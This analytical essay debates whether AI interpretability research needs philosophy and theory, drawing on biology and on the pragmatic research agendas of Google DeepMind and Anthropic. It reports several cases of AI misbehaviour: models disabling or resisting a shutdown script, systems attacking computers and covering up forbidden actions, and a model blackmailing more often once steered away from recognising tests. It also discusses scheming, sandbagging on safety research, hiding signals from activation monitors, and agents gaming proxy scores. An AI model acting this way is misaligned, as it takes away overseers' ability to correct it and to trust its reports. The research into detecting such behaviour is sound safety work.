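In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and called their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Using such a probe as a lie detector requires assuming that the activations show what the model believes and that lying means stating something one doesn't believe. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann questioned whether the activations show beliefs at all.

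Levinstein and Herrmann found in tests that the probes often relied on something that merely correlated with truth in the training examples. They also argued that information is a belief only if the model uses it. Partly in response, Marks and Tegmark built better datasets and changed the activations along the directions their own probes had found. The models then treated false statements as true and vice versa.

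Interpretability researchers didn't strictly need philosophers to tell them that a probe can find information the model doesn't use, but someone still had to apply that idea to belief.

Deception raises a harder problem because someone has to decide which deception is harmful, and a detector can't do that. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that all withhold information. One hides from regulators that a model can write malware. Another stops the model from giving out public figures' home addresses. The last withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and tells them to get emergency care. A perfect detector of withheld information would flag all three, but a developer would want to remove only the first.

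The usual objection is that practical tests expose bad tools without any theory. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of saliency maps. A 2020 paper reported that these maps barely changed when researchers randomized layers of the model, so the maps could hardly be showing what the model had learned. Google DeepMind's team likewise says it would have struggled to judge SAEs confidently without trying them on practical tasks.

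But a practical test also depends on assumptions. DeepMind's team warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. If the model makes such an admission in 95 of a benchmark's 100 lies, the detector catches 95% of them, but it would catch none from a model that never admits to lying. To improve the benchmark, an engineer has to think about what kinds of lies there are.

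Tools that describe activations in words can lead to a similar mistake. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that such a tool might describe a model as "reasoning about being evaluated" when the activation encodes nothing of the kind.

So the claim about tools is right, but it doesn't call for much theory. The saliency test needed only the idea that a picture of what a model has learned should change if someone erases what it learned. Researchers can also check one tool against another that makes different assumptions. And a field can make a lot of progress with vague concepts. *Biology Needs Philosophy, But What Philosophy?* (DiFrisco and Orzack, 2026) cites the historian Hans-Jörg Rheinberger's observation that molecular biology rose spectacularly without an exact definition of a gene.

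### Concepts that changed experiments in biology

Biology has a longer record of conceptual work than interpretability. In *Why science needs philosophy* (2019), Laplane, Mantovani and colleagues, a group of philosophers and scientists, argued that such work had changed what biologists do in the laboratory.

Their first example is stem cells, which can renew themselves and produce other types of cell. The philosopher Lucie Laplane found that biologists were using the word "stemness" for four different properties. In *Towards a classification of stem cells*, Laplane and Solary (2019) distinguish these properties by two questions that experiments can answer: whether other cells in the tissue can become stem cells, and whether stemness depends on the niche, meaning the cells' immediate surroundings.

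| Kind of stemness | Can other cells acquire it? | Does it depend on the niche? | What a cancer treatment should target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | No | No | The stem cells |
| Dispositional | No | Yes | The stem cells and the niche |
| Relational | Yes | Yes | The niche |
| Systemic | Yes | No | Neither would be enough |

The classification matters for cancer because a small group of stem cells may sustain a whole tumour. Killing them helps only if other cells don't take their place. When researchers killed the stem cells in mice with colon cancer, other cells became stem cells in the original tumour but not in the liver, where the cancer had spread. This suggests that stemness in that cancer depends on a particular niche. Some breast cancer cells, by contrast, became stem cells again in laboratory culture, without a niche.

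The false-belief task in psychology is an even clearer case. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described its basic logic in 1978, and psychologists first used the task with children in 1983. Suppose Anna puts some chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and someone moves it to a drawer. A child who expects Anna to look in the cupboard understands that Anna's belief differs from the facts. If the chocolate had stayed in the cupboard, a child who knew only its location would also have answered correctly. The test works because the rival hypotheses predict different results, as they do for a well-chosen pair of inputs in an interchange intervention.

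Thomas Pradeu's work on immunity took much longer to produce something testable. In 2006, he and a colleague criticised the traditional view that the immune system attacks what is foreign and spares the body's own cells. As elsiejang1 points out in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, the immune system tolerates gut bacteria, which are foreign, and sometimes attacks tumours, which are not. Pradeu and other researchers later proposed that it responds to sudden changes.

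*Dynamical model and geometric insights in the discontinuity theory of immunity* (Mauffette Denis, Mochulska and colleagues, 2025) expresses this idea in equations. In the simulations, the immune system eliminates a fast-growing infection, while a slow-growing one can become chronic. Whether the immune system eliminates an infection depends on the infection's growth rate and not on its initial size, unless that is very large. This is a definite prediction, but it came almost twenty years after the first criticism, and the researchers say that how the theory would work in practice "remains murky".

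Much of the praise for these cases comes from people involved in them. Laplane and Pradeu both helped write the 2019 article that presents their work as successful. The stem cell biologist Hans Clevers offered some outside support, suggesting that Laplane's analysis was readily applicable to experiments.

DiFrisco and Orzack are more sceptical. They think most philosophy of biology is of little use to biologists, because its authors often know too little biology and write mainly for other philosophers. One of Pradeu's works had 62 citations in biology and general science journals and theses, compared with 70 in philosophy. They add that citations alone are not evidence of important influence.

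Yet they also think that biologists need a better account of what a cell type is. Biologists now sort cells into types with software that groups them by which genes are active. The groups can change with the software's settings and the sequencing method, and they don't necessarily correspond to anything important about how the body works or develops. People who train SAEs have much the same problem, because dictionaries of different sizes divide the same activations differently.

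Like "stemness", "feature" also has several meanings. Williams and colleagues note that researchers use it both for something inside a network, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Separating the two helps people ask clearer questions, but it doesn't give them a test as specific as Laplane's.

A proposal by Lee Sharkey, which elsiejang1 describes, comes closer. In 2025, Sharkey argued that the field had never adequately defined a feature and suggested using mechanisms as the basic unit. A mechanism is a component of the weights that researchers can remove without changing the output on inputs that don't need it. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it shouldn't affect an answer about French grammar. The definition itself provides a test, although the methods based on it don't yet scale to large models.

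### Questions that behaviour can't settle

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao compares understanding a model's mechanisms to using a debugger, which lets programmers inspect a program while it runs. Without one, they often make the program print messages, but each message provides only a few bits of information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. Programmers who switch to a debugger may find that many of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help most when a model's behaviour fits several hypotheses, such as when it might be scheming.

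If an honest model and a scheming model gave the same answers on every test, nobody could tell them apart by analyzing the answers. Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on Anthropic's alignment tests came close to posing this problem.

Examining the model's internals did not fully settle the matter either. Google DeepMind's team points out that the vector for test awareness might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour. In that case, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doubts that this happened, but ruling it out requires knowing what the vector represents.

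Simple methods often work, though. The same team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The model was solving maths problems and had learned that it would be shut down before it finished. The team read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came before everything else, it always complied, so they didn't need to study its activations.

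Stephen Casper of MIT made a general case for simple methods in 2023. *EIS II*, from his series *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, tells a story inspired by a Google image service that had labelled black people as gorillas. A researcher called Alice works hard to find the neurons and weights responsible, and writes a paper with five kinds of evidence. But when someone edits the model according to her hypothesis, it starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain very few images of black people. Adding more and retraining the model mostly fixes the problem.

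The story is invented, so it isn't evidence that simple methods usually win. One reader pointed out that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. Casper's main point is that engineers should judge interpretability by the same standard as any other way of learning about a model. He also argued that studying mechanisms is not the only way to deal with deception. But he did not give up on the field. He co-authored the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues and titled a later instalment of his series "A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability".

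Even people who defend interpretability concede much of this. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Potts wrote that he could not point to a real success in safety. His example was GPT-4o, which had become extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for it. The Sonnet 4.5 audit later that year is a better example in interpretability's favour, but it used a very simple method.

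In most of these successes, the model was not trying to hide anything. Gemini's written reasoning happened to reveal its confusion, whereas a scheming model might write something reassuring. Even in the shutdown case, other researchers found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted after receiving the clearer instruction. DeepMind's team couldn't investigate why because it had no access to those models' internals.

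A harder test used 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them. AI agents investigating the models did best with tools that relied only on the models' outputs. Tools that examined the internals helped with the easiest models. But on models trained more robustly against discovery, tools that had helped with the easier ones often made the agents do worse. So in the cases that most resemble scheming, examining the internals did not yet give investigators the hoped-for advantage.

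This doesn't refute Gao's claim, which is about what people could learn with a much better understanding. A commenter on his post adds that if developers train a model against a signal in its activations, the model may learn to hide that signal. A deeper understanding might let them correct the cause instead. Another commenter fears that a model could encrypt its thoughts, in which case the activations might not help either.

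Gao is right that behaviour can't settle every question, but this is mostly an argument for tools that read a model's internals. An argument for conceptual work must also show that engineers can't build or interpret those tools without better concepts. The possible confusion about the test-awareness vector is a modest reason to think they can't.

### Whether understanding outlasts the models

Gao also values understanding because future systems will probably be very different from today's. He compares using a method that nobody understands to fixing broken software by changing settings that sound relevant until it works. Nobody can say when such a fix will stop working. People who know why a method works have a better idea of which changes might break it.

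Potts makes a similar argument from structural engineering, where builders need models of how wind affects a structure. An engineer who has only seen a bridge stand in light winds can't tell what a storm will do to it. The learning-rate method shows that theory can help neural network engineers in the same way, since it lets them apply results from a small model to a large one.

Google DeepMind's team replies that much of what interpretability researchers do doesn't transfer well anyway. It also expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models, in which case studying the best current models is a reasonable way to prepare. This is a strong reply to people who assume theory will last merely because it is theory. A detailed account of a circuit in GPT-2 small may teach us nothing about Gemini, but a simple recipe can transfer easily. For example, an engineer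 can make a probe for a new model by collecting new activations and training it again.

But the same passage partly supports Gao. DeepMind's team considers what to study if future systems turn out to be very different, and suggests topics that have stayed relevant for years and across designs, such as superposition in representations and in computation. These are among the field's most theoretical subjects. The commenter who told Gao that full understanding was unattainable also thought many ambitious projects were more likely than pragmatic ones to apply to very different systems.

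Knowing why a method works can help it survive, but only if the explanation is correct and includes the conditions under which it applies. A theory can stay relevant without being true, as the recent doubts about superposition in neurons show. The toy model gives its conditions quite well, predicting that superposition should become less common as features become less sparse. An engineer with a new model can check the sparsity condition, at least in principle, before using a method that depends on it.

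### Whether a short explanation can exist

Hendrycks and Hiscott raise a more basic doubt about understanding. They describe AI models as complex systems, in which many weak connections produce behaviour that the individual parts don't have. They think that tracing a model's behaviour to particular neurons and circuits starts at the wrong level, as a meteorologist would by following every molecule to predict the weather.

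They also make an argument about size. The weights of an advanced model can take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so a paragraph that explained the whole model would be about a billionth of its size. If such a paragraph could exist, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model.

This is a good argument against expecting a short, complete explanation of one model. But a short theory can still describe something many models have in common without reproducing any of them. The claim that networks store more features than they have dimensions, for example, is short, and it is either true or false of a given layer.

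Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend looking for general rules at a higher level, and they favour representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons, for example to make a model more honest. That method needs concepts too, because someone has to decide which pattern stands for honesty. Williams and colleagues add that mechanisms exist at many levels. Biologists study the mechanisms of organs as well as those of cells, so looking for mechanisms doesn't require starting with the smallest parts.

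Their strongest point is that a summary of a model leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people trying to explain something look for general patterns and so may overlook exceptions. The compact proofs for the four-number network support their concern, since the shorter proofs guaranteed much lower accuracy.

Potts is more optimistic. He notes that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be a good deal easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is persuasive about experiments, because researchers can record every activation and repeat any run exactly. It helps less that people built the networks, since the weights were set by training rather than by a designer. A theory that leaves exceptions unexplained can still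 be worth having, but a safety team shouldn't treat it as a guarantee.

### Discoveries nobody could have planned

DeepMind's team asks researchers to connect their work to a concrete goal. One commenter on the team's statement objected that this kind of reasoning steers people away from important science. They asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. An earlier comment on *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* made the same argument with Galileo, who would have struggled to give a practical reason for studying astronomy.

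Potts lists several fields that people once considered irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption and information theory before digital communication. He also saw neural networks, once considered a dead end, become central to AI, which has made him reluctant to dismiss any field outright.

Examples like Newton and Darwin show that unplanned breakthroughs happen, but not how often. People remember Newton for his mechanics and largely forget his years of alchemy, and they have never heard of most of the people who followed their curiosity and found nothing. Whether theory is a better investment than tool-building depends on how often theory projects succeed. Suppose a tool-building project is worth 1 on average, and a theory project is worth 500 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Theory projects are then worth 5 on average if one in 100 succeeds, but only 0.05 if one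 in 10,000 does.

Google DeepMind's team accepts that the largest insights may come from undirected work, though its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team suspects that too many people already do such work, because many researchers enjoy it most. It also says that recognizing a great idea is harder than persevering with one.

Another objection in the thread is that curiosity may have helped create the problem. One participant asked whether curiosity had not driven most AI progress until commercial motives took over in recent years. The original commenter replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, but that the field put this aim aside when it began scaling up deep learning and chasing measurable results. The commenter admitted that this explanation was not fully satisfactory, because such a theory is easy to fit to the past.

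The history of neural networks supports both of them. DiFrisco and Orzack describe McCulloch and Pitts's mathematical model of the nervous system as perhaps the most successful early contribution of philosophy to biology. The model drew on formal logic and became the conceptual basis of neural networks. Nobody could have planned its consequences, which include the systems that safety researchers now worry about.

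Interpretability can also speed up AI development. Potts says the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. He counts this in the field's favour, but someone who wants AI to advance more slowly might not. The commenter considers interpretability one of the few kinds of safety research that seem reliably beneficial, which is too confident if understanding networks also helps people build stronger ones.

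The commenter and a critic in the thread also disagreed about how progress usually happens. The critic argued that the vast majority of it comes from engineering and other incremental work, and that such work can substantially reduce the risks from AI. The commenter did not deny that this was possible, but thought it would depend too much on luck. Neither offered evidence that would settle the matter. The claim about unplanned discoveries is a good reason not to demand an application from every project, but a funder can't use it to choose between projects, since anyone with a useless theory could make the same claim.

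### What to ask of theory

The argument is strongest when it is about tools. Engineers build them on some idea of what a feature, a belief or a deception is, and a wrong idea can waste years of work, as the history of SAEs suggests. This justifies paying some people to examine those ideas without expecting them to produce a tool. It doesn't settle how much of a team's effort should go to theory, or show that theory must come first, because researchers often improve a concept by building something and watching it fail.

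A funder can reasonably ask for something other than a tool. The conceptual work that changed biology came from people who knew the science well, and it gave researchers a new experiment or prediction. DiFrisco and Orzack think that conceptual analysis should change how scientists reason and work. Google DeepMind's standard is similar. For a project that aims at understanding, the team accepts a prediction about the effect of an intervention, as long as the understanding matters for safety.

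Some of the field's ideas meet this standard better than others. The superposition hypothesis led to a prediction about the car circuit that Cammarata could check. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism, by contrast, still needs a definition of the minds it applies to. Writing that definition would produce no tool, but it would let other researchers find out whether the principle is true.

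## How theory and engineering share the work

Even if theory is worth funding, an interpretability team still has to decide how much time to spend on it. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic published their answers about a year apart. Both now prioritize safety problems in current models and leave some room for basic science.

### Google DeepMind's rules

Google DeepMind's team used to aim for a near-complete account of how networks work. By December 2025 the team was disappointed with the results of such work, including its own. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that mattered most, such as long written reasoning by models that act as agents. Meanwhile, models had become more interesting to study. People had theorised for years about models that behave differently when they recognise a test, but had seen only minor signs of it before 2025.

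The team now looks for a "North Star", a goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. One such goal is to stop models from behaving differently during tests. The models that matter most don't exist yet, so the team picks a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. In this case, the task is to find a model that already behaves differently during tests and suppress the difference. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star. Lowering an SAE's reconstruction error doesn't qualify, because the team can't name a goal it would advance.

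Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed this approach in a project that the team supervised. Training data sometimes contain misleading cues that developers can't remove, such as hints that the model is in training. The North Star was to control what a model learns from such data. In the proxy task, every training example contained a misleading cue, and Casademunt and Juang had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. This method can also prevent emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations.

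In a project that aims at understanding, the proxy task can be a single prediction, preferably about behaviour. The claim "This dictionary entry represents test awareness" is weak evidence because it relies on the same concepts that are in doubt. "Steering with this vector will make the model blackmail people more often" is better because anyone can check it without accepting those concepts.

The team also tries the simplest methods first, which usually means prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning. Complicated methods have more settings and more bugs, and engineers are less likely to use them. The team no longer thinks that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its outputs. One of the best methods for drawing out knowledge a model is hiding has been to write the start of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue.

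Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but for a limited time. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommended starting in a promising setting and checking after about two weeks whether the exploration had produced anything testable. The team took roughly this approach with Gemini 3 Pro's training transcripts. It found some odd behaviour, including a model that wrote "My trust in reality is fading", but the work became much more productive once the team chose a tentative goal.

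Conceptual work can still help. In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team lists "conceptual progress on model psychology" among the ways to contribute. Safety researchers borrow words such as "goal" and "belief" from human psychology and hope that they apply to models. The team wants to know whether these words do apply, and cites Stewart Slocum's work on whether a model trained on invented documents really believes the false facts in them. It also says that simple approaches to detecting deception have serious conceptual problems.

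The team suspects that each network has some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team's successes have come from the legible part. It says its change of approach doesn't depend on this hypothesis, but an auditor should hope the hypothesis is true, because a danger that came from the messy part would be much harder to find.

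### Anthropic's priorities

Anthropic started from a similar ambition. In a 2025 essay, Amodei compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal the inner workings of a model. According to Lindsey, the company's interpretability team long focused on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how they work together. By December 2026 the team had turned to research that could help safety work within 18 months.

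Part of the reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how models reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When the text doesn't show how a model reached its answer, safety teams have to study the model's activations.

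Anthropic also has more incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of the situation influenced it, and they have to explain their findings to the public. Lindsey's team has put a lot of effort into these investigations, including one into an incident during cyber tests with the UK's AI Security Institute.

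The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey writes that it has been difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but that translating activations into text is proving tractable. Such translations are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs, though they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

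Lindsey also says that the team's applied work continues "alongside basic science of model cognition and generalization", and that the team has taken up new research describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction. But "basic science" is broader than conceptual foundations work. A study of how training on one task changes a model's behaviour on others would count as basic science, even if it produced only facts about that model.

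Anthropic was still publishing conceptual work three months before the update. Turner and colleagues studied interference weights, the misleading connections between unrelated features, in a one-layer transformer. They first had to define interference. They chose to judge each connection separately, by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps, rather than look for a set of "real" weights behind the model's actual ones. If researchers could identify interference reliably, they could remove it and read the circuits that remain. That is the old agenda of full decomposition, which is no longer the team's main focus.

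Google DeepMind's team wants its work to prove useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that does so in two to five. Anthropic's 18-month horizon leaves much less time to turn a definition into something useful.

### How a simple vector exposed a misleading test

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is both teams' favourite kind of success, and it needed very little theory. Nanda describes the method as taking the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, one like "you're in a test" and one like "you are talking to a real user". If **a** stands for the activations on each prompt, the steering vector is

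**v** = **a**(test) − **a**(real user)

During an alignment test, researchers replace the model's activations **h** with **h** − *c***v**, where *c* sets the strength. Suppose the activations were two numbers, (5, 2) on the first prompt and (1, 2) on the second. Their difference, **v**, is (4, 0). With *c* = 0.5, activations of (6, 3) during the test become (4, 3), so only the number that differed between the prompts changes.

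This raised the measured rate of misbehaviour from 0% to roughly 8%. Better test data would have been hard to produce, because models can tell when another language model wrote a test, which rules out most of the easy ways to make one. SAEs did not work better than the vector from a single pair of prompts. Researchers had hoped that SAEs would find cleaner directions for abstract concepts, and Google DeepMind's team says it would have predicted in 2024 that they would make this kind of steering easier.

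Ideas still helped at the start. People had long discussed the possibility that models would recognise tests, so a score of 0% looked suspicious as well as encouraging. Steering along a direction also fits the linear representation hypothesis, although researchers could try it without settling whether the hypothesis was true.

In the experiment, several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but didn't make it blackmail anyone. So a model may treat a situation as a test without saying so, and researchers need a better account of what test awareness is. Google DeepMind's team wonders whether the model was recognising fictional scenarios in general rather than tests in particular.

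The choice between these vectors also affects how to read the result. Lindsey's team was trying to measure the rate of misbehaviour, so it could not just pick the vector that caused the most. If ten vectors gave rates between 0% and 8%, reporting only the highest would exaggerate the problem. The result is therefore better evidence that the perfect score was misleading than of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use.

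### The global workspace and the Jacobian lens

In the 1980s, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the mind has a "global workspace". Many specialised processes run at once, most of them unconsciously. A few pieces of information at a time enter the workspace, where all the other processes can use them. Someone who notices the smell of smoke can talk about it, remember it and run from it because the information has reached the parts of the mind that do each of these things.

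Anthropic applied this idea to language models in a 2026 paper that also introduced the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates what an activation in a middle layer tends to make the model output later. It multiplies the activation by the averaged Jacobian, a table of how changes in the activations affect the outputs. This in effect gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens indicate which concepts the model is representing.

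Noisy positions can badly distort the average. For example, if raising one number in the layer changes the score for "Paris" by 2 at one position, by 4 at another and by −30 at a third, where the calculation is noisy, the average is −8, even though the two good positions average 3. The improved lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey discards clusters of such noisy positions, filters out misleading tokens, and traces influence back through the network using a less noisy method that other researchers had introduced. In their tests, it was better than earlier versions at revealing intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

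The psychological theory is decades older than the lens, but Anthropic introduced the lens and its workspace account of language models together. Readers therefore can't tell from the publication dates whether the team built the lens to look for a workspace or began to think of one because of what it saw with the lens, and either is plausible. Researchers have used simpler lenses since 2020, when a blogger known as nostalgebraist applied a model's final output step to its middle layers, which required no theory of the mind.

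The theory depends on the lens more than the reverse, since someone who thinks the comparison with human minds is mistaken can still use the lens. Averaging over many texts keeps the effects that an activation has almost everywhere and cancels many that depend on context. A sceptic could therefore object that the lens is bound to find widely available concepts, much as an SAE returns sparse directions whether or not the network uses them. Answering that objection requires a test that doesn't rely on the lens.

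### Findings that changed how people build models

Potts lists other cases in which studying networks led to better ones. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image activate a network's features. With it, they found that the first layers of a leading image classifier processed images too coarsely, and they used this finding to design a better classifier.

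In a more recent case, researchers found that image transformers used unimportant background patches to store information about the whole picture, which made their internal maps of the image noisy. Adding a few blank tokens, called registers, gave the models somewhere else to store that information. Designers similarly improved state space models by changing their architecture to make it easier to do the kind of copying that induction heads do.

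Potts also mentions how transformers represent word order. Early models labelled each token with its absolute position. Researchers studied what the models learned and used their findings to develop better schemes, many of which represent the distance between tokens instead. These schemes helped make today's very long inputs possible.

Most of these cases began when someone noticed something odd in a network. They are good evidence that looking closely at networks is useful, but weaker evidence that definitions and theorems are. The best example of conceptual work on Potts's list is causal abstraction, which improved methods for steering language models. Potts counts nearly all analysis of how networks learn as interpretability, including informal experiments, so it is not surprising that he finds interpretability behind every major innovation. Nearly all of his examples made models more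 capable rather than safer.

### Exploring first

Google DeepMind's statement contrasts its approach with that of Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic. The team picks an interesting question or behaviour and tries whatever comes to mind until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful before that, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

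The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed more often. Nobody would have chosen that as a target in advance, but it showed that they had found something that affected the model's behavior.

Lindsey's team might have abandoned its project on the Assistant character if it had followed Google DeepMind's rules strictly. The rules allow two weeks of exploration and one limited extension, so a project with nothing to test would end after about four weeks, possibly before the team had found a clear goal. Google DeepMind's team would probably be less strict, since it says that the right length varies and that two weeks can be treated as a time to check in.

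It also gives two reasons why Lindsey's team can work more freely. The team is often among the first to study the internals of a new frontier model, so even unplanned work is likely to find something, and its members are unusually good at judging which leads to follow. A doctoral student studying an old open model has neither advantage. The two teams therefore disagree mostly about who should follow the rules, and both want results that others can check.

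### When the score replaces understanding

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers judge this kind of work by two standards, how much it helps them understand and how much it moves a chosen metric, and that the second tends to displace the first. Working with a model's internals takes more effort than working with its outputs. If researchers compare every project with simple methods that avoid this effort, they will keep the projects that beat those methods, even if other projects taught people more.

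The post's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, a tool from May 2026 that translates activations into text. Its developers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation. Since the explanation may also be false, the post concludes that the tool may fail on both scoreboards. That seems too harsh on the practical side, because a monitor that raises alarms at the right times can be useful even if its explanations are sometimes wrong, as long as people don't treat them as a record of the model's thoughts.

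Google DeepMind's team would reply that a task can measure understanding. In the hidden-goal exercise, Anthropic let the auditing teams investigate freely, then gave them one of 52 strange behaviours the model had learned. The teams had to explain its root cause, so the exercise tested more than their ability to spot that something was wrong. Google DeepMind's team also expects comparisons with simpler methods mainly from people who propose a new method, and less from people who want to explain something.

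The objection is stronger for ambitious projects. Google DeepMind's team thinks people should judge complete reverse-engineering by its results on tasks as well. ARC's attempt to explain a network with 432 parameters might not improve results on any safety task for years, and this would be little evidence about whether its approach would eventually work.

Proxy tasks can also stop measuring what researchers care about. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of Google DeepMind's statement, criticizes the statement for not explaining how anyone would notice. The statement tells researchers to look for flaws in their own proxy tasks, but not when or who should do it. One remedy is to give a different group a second task that the first group never sees. If a lie detector improves from 70% to 90% on its usual benchmark but stays at 60% on the second task, the benchmark has probably stopped tracking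 the goal.

### The next researcher and the whole field

When the Google DeepMind team complains about too much curiosity-driven science, it is mainly advising the next researcher, who it thinks would probably do more good with a pragmatic project. The team still wants some of the field to do basic science. It calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and says that work on it need not stop.

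The risk of arriving too late can make a theory project worth less than an applied one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the theory project has a 2% chance of a result worth 40 and the applied project has a 60% chance of a result worth 1. The theory project is worth more on average, at 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. But if there is also a 50% chance that the theory arrives too late to help with the systems it was meant for, its value falls to 0.4, and the applied project is better. The two are equal when the chance of arriving too late is 25%.

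On these averages, a team with one theory project has a 98% chance of failing, which is hard to accept if it has incidents to investigate this month. If 50 groups across the field each try a different idea, and their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 64%. It can therefore make sense for a company's safety team to do mostly applied work while universities and independent funders pay for theory.

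The value of one more project also depends on how many people are already working on similar ones. If the best ten theory questions each have a 2% chance of success and the eleventh has a 1% chance, a new theorist's project is worth 0.4 even without a deadline. That is a reason for the new researcher to choose applied work, but not for the ten theorists already working on the better questions to stop.

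So it matters how many people do each kind of work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers worked on reverse-engineering networks, and 30 to 60 on pragmatic work. These figures fit Google DeepMind's impression, but they are rough. The pragmatic group includes the philosopher David Chalmers, so it probably covers more than pragmatic work, and much of the reverse-engineering work is empirical rather than conceptual. Google DeepMind's team also finds it hard to tell whether reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

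The figures also predate Anthropic's update. One of the largest groups working on complete reverse-engineering has now moved in the direction Google DeepMind recommended, and advice to the next researcher has to change once enough people have followed it. The case for adding another pragmatic researcher is therefore probably weaker than it was in December 2025, although the growing number of incidents has also made applied work more valuable.

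One commenter on Google DeepMind's statement worried that new safety researchers who see only short applied projects may never learn about the more ambitious goal of fundamentally understanding intelligence. The commenter contrasted them with older researchers, who knew what they were giving up when they abandoned that goal. Without that knowledge, the field could find it hard to return to theory later. The expected values above leave out this risk because they treat each project separately.

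If his own livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model, Potts would rely for now on large teams of people and AI systems that try to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to fail eventually. He wants the field to do deeper theoretical work, produce more practical successes, and depend less on AI safety for its justification.

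### When AI does the research

Google DeepMind's team wants AI systems to do much of the work of interpretability. It is interested in agents that use interpretability tools on their own and in models that learn to describe activations in words. The team thinks people should learn to work this way now, in case progress in AI capabilities speeds up sharply.

How this affects the choice between theory and applied work depends on what AI speeds up. In the table, the first two rows repeat the example above, and the other two add AI researchers:

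| Assumption | Theory project | Applied project |
|---|---|---|
| Theory always arrives in time | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Theory has a 50% chance of arriving too late | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| AI lowers that chance to 20% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| AI also raises the applied project's chance of success to 90% | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The third row assumes that AI speeds up theory without changing the deadline. If the same systems also make dangerous models arrive sooner, theorists may gain nothing, because the benefit depends on how fast theory progresses relative to the models it is about.

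AI agents will probably help most where they can tell whether they have succeeded. Proxy tasks suit them because these tasks come with a score, and an agent can try hundreds of steering vectors while a person tries a few. Flaws in a task also become more dangerous when agents work on it, since an agent may find a way to raise the score without solving the problem. Some theory has an equally clear test. For example, a computer can check a proof about circuits, but it can't check whether the proof uses a sensible definition of a circuit.

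Trust is also a problem because, as Google DeepMind's team notes, a scheming model might deliberately do poor work, including on safety research. If such a model studied another model's activations and reported no sign of a hidden goal, people would need a way to check the report without relying on the honesty of the model that wrote it.

AI could also produce explanations faster than people can judge them. The tiny XOR network had tens of thousands of interpretations that passed the usual tests. Users of a system that proposed a thousand circuits a day for Claude would have the same problem on a much larger scale, and they would need better standards of evidence before they could use most of its findings.
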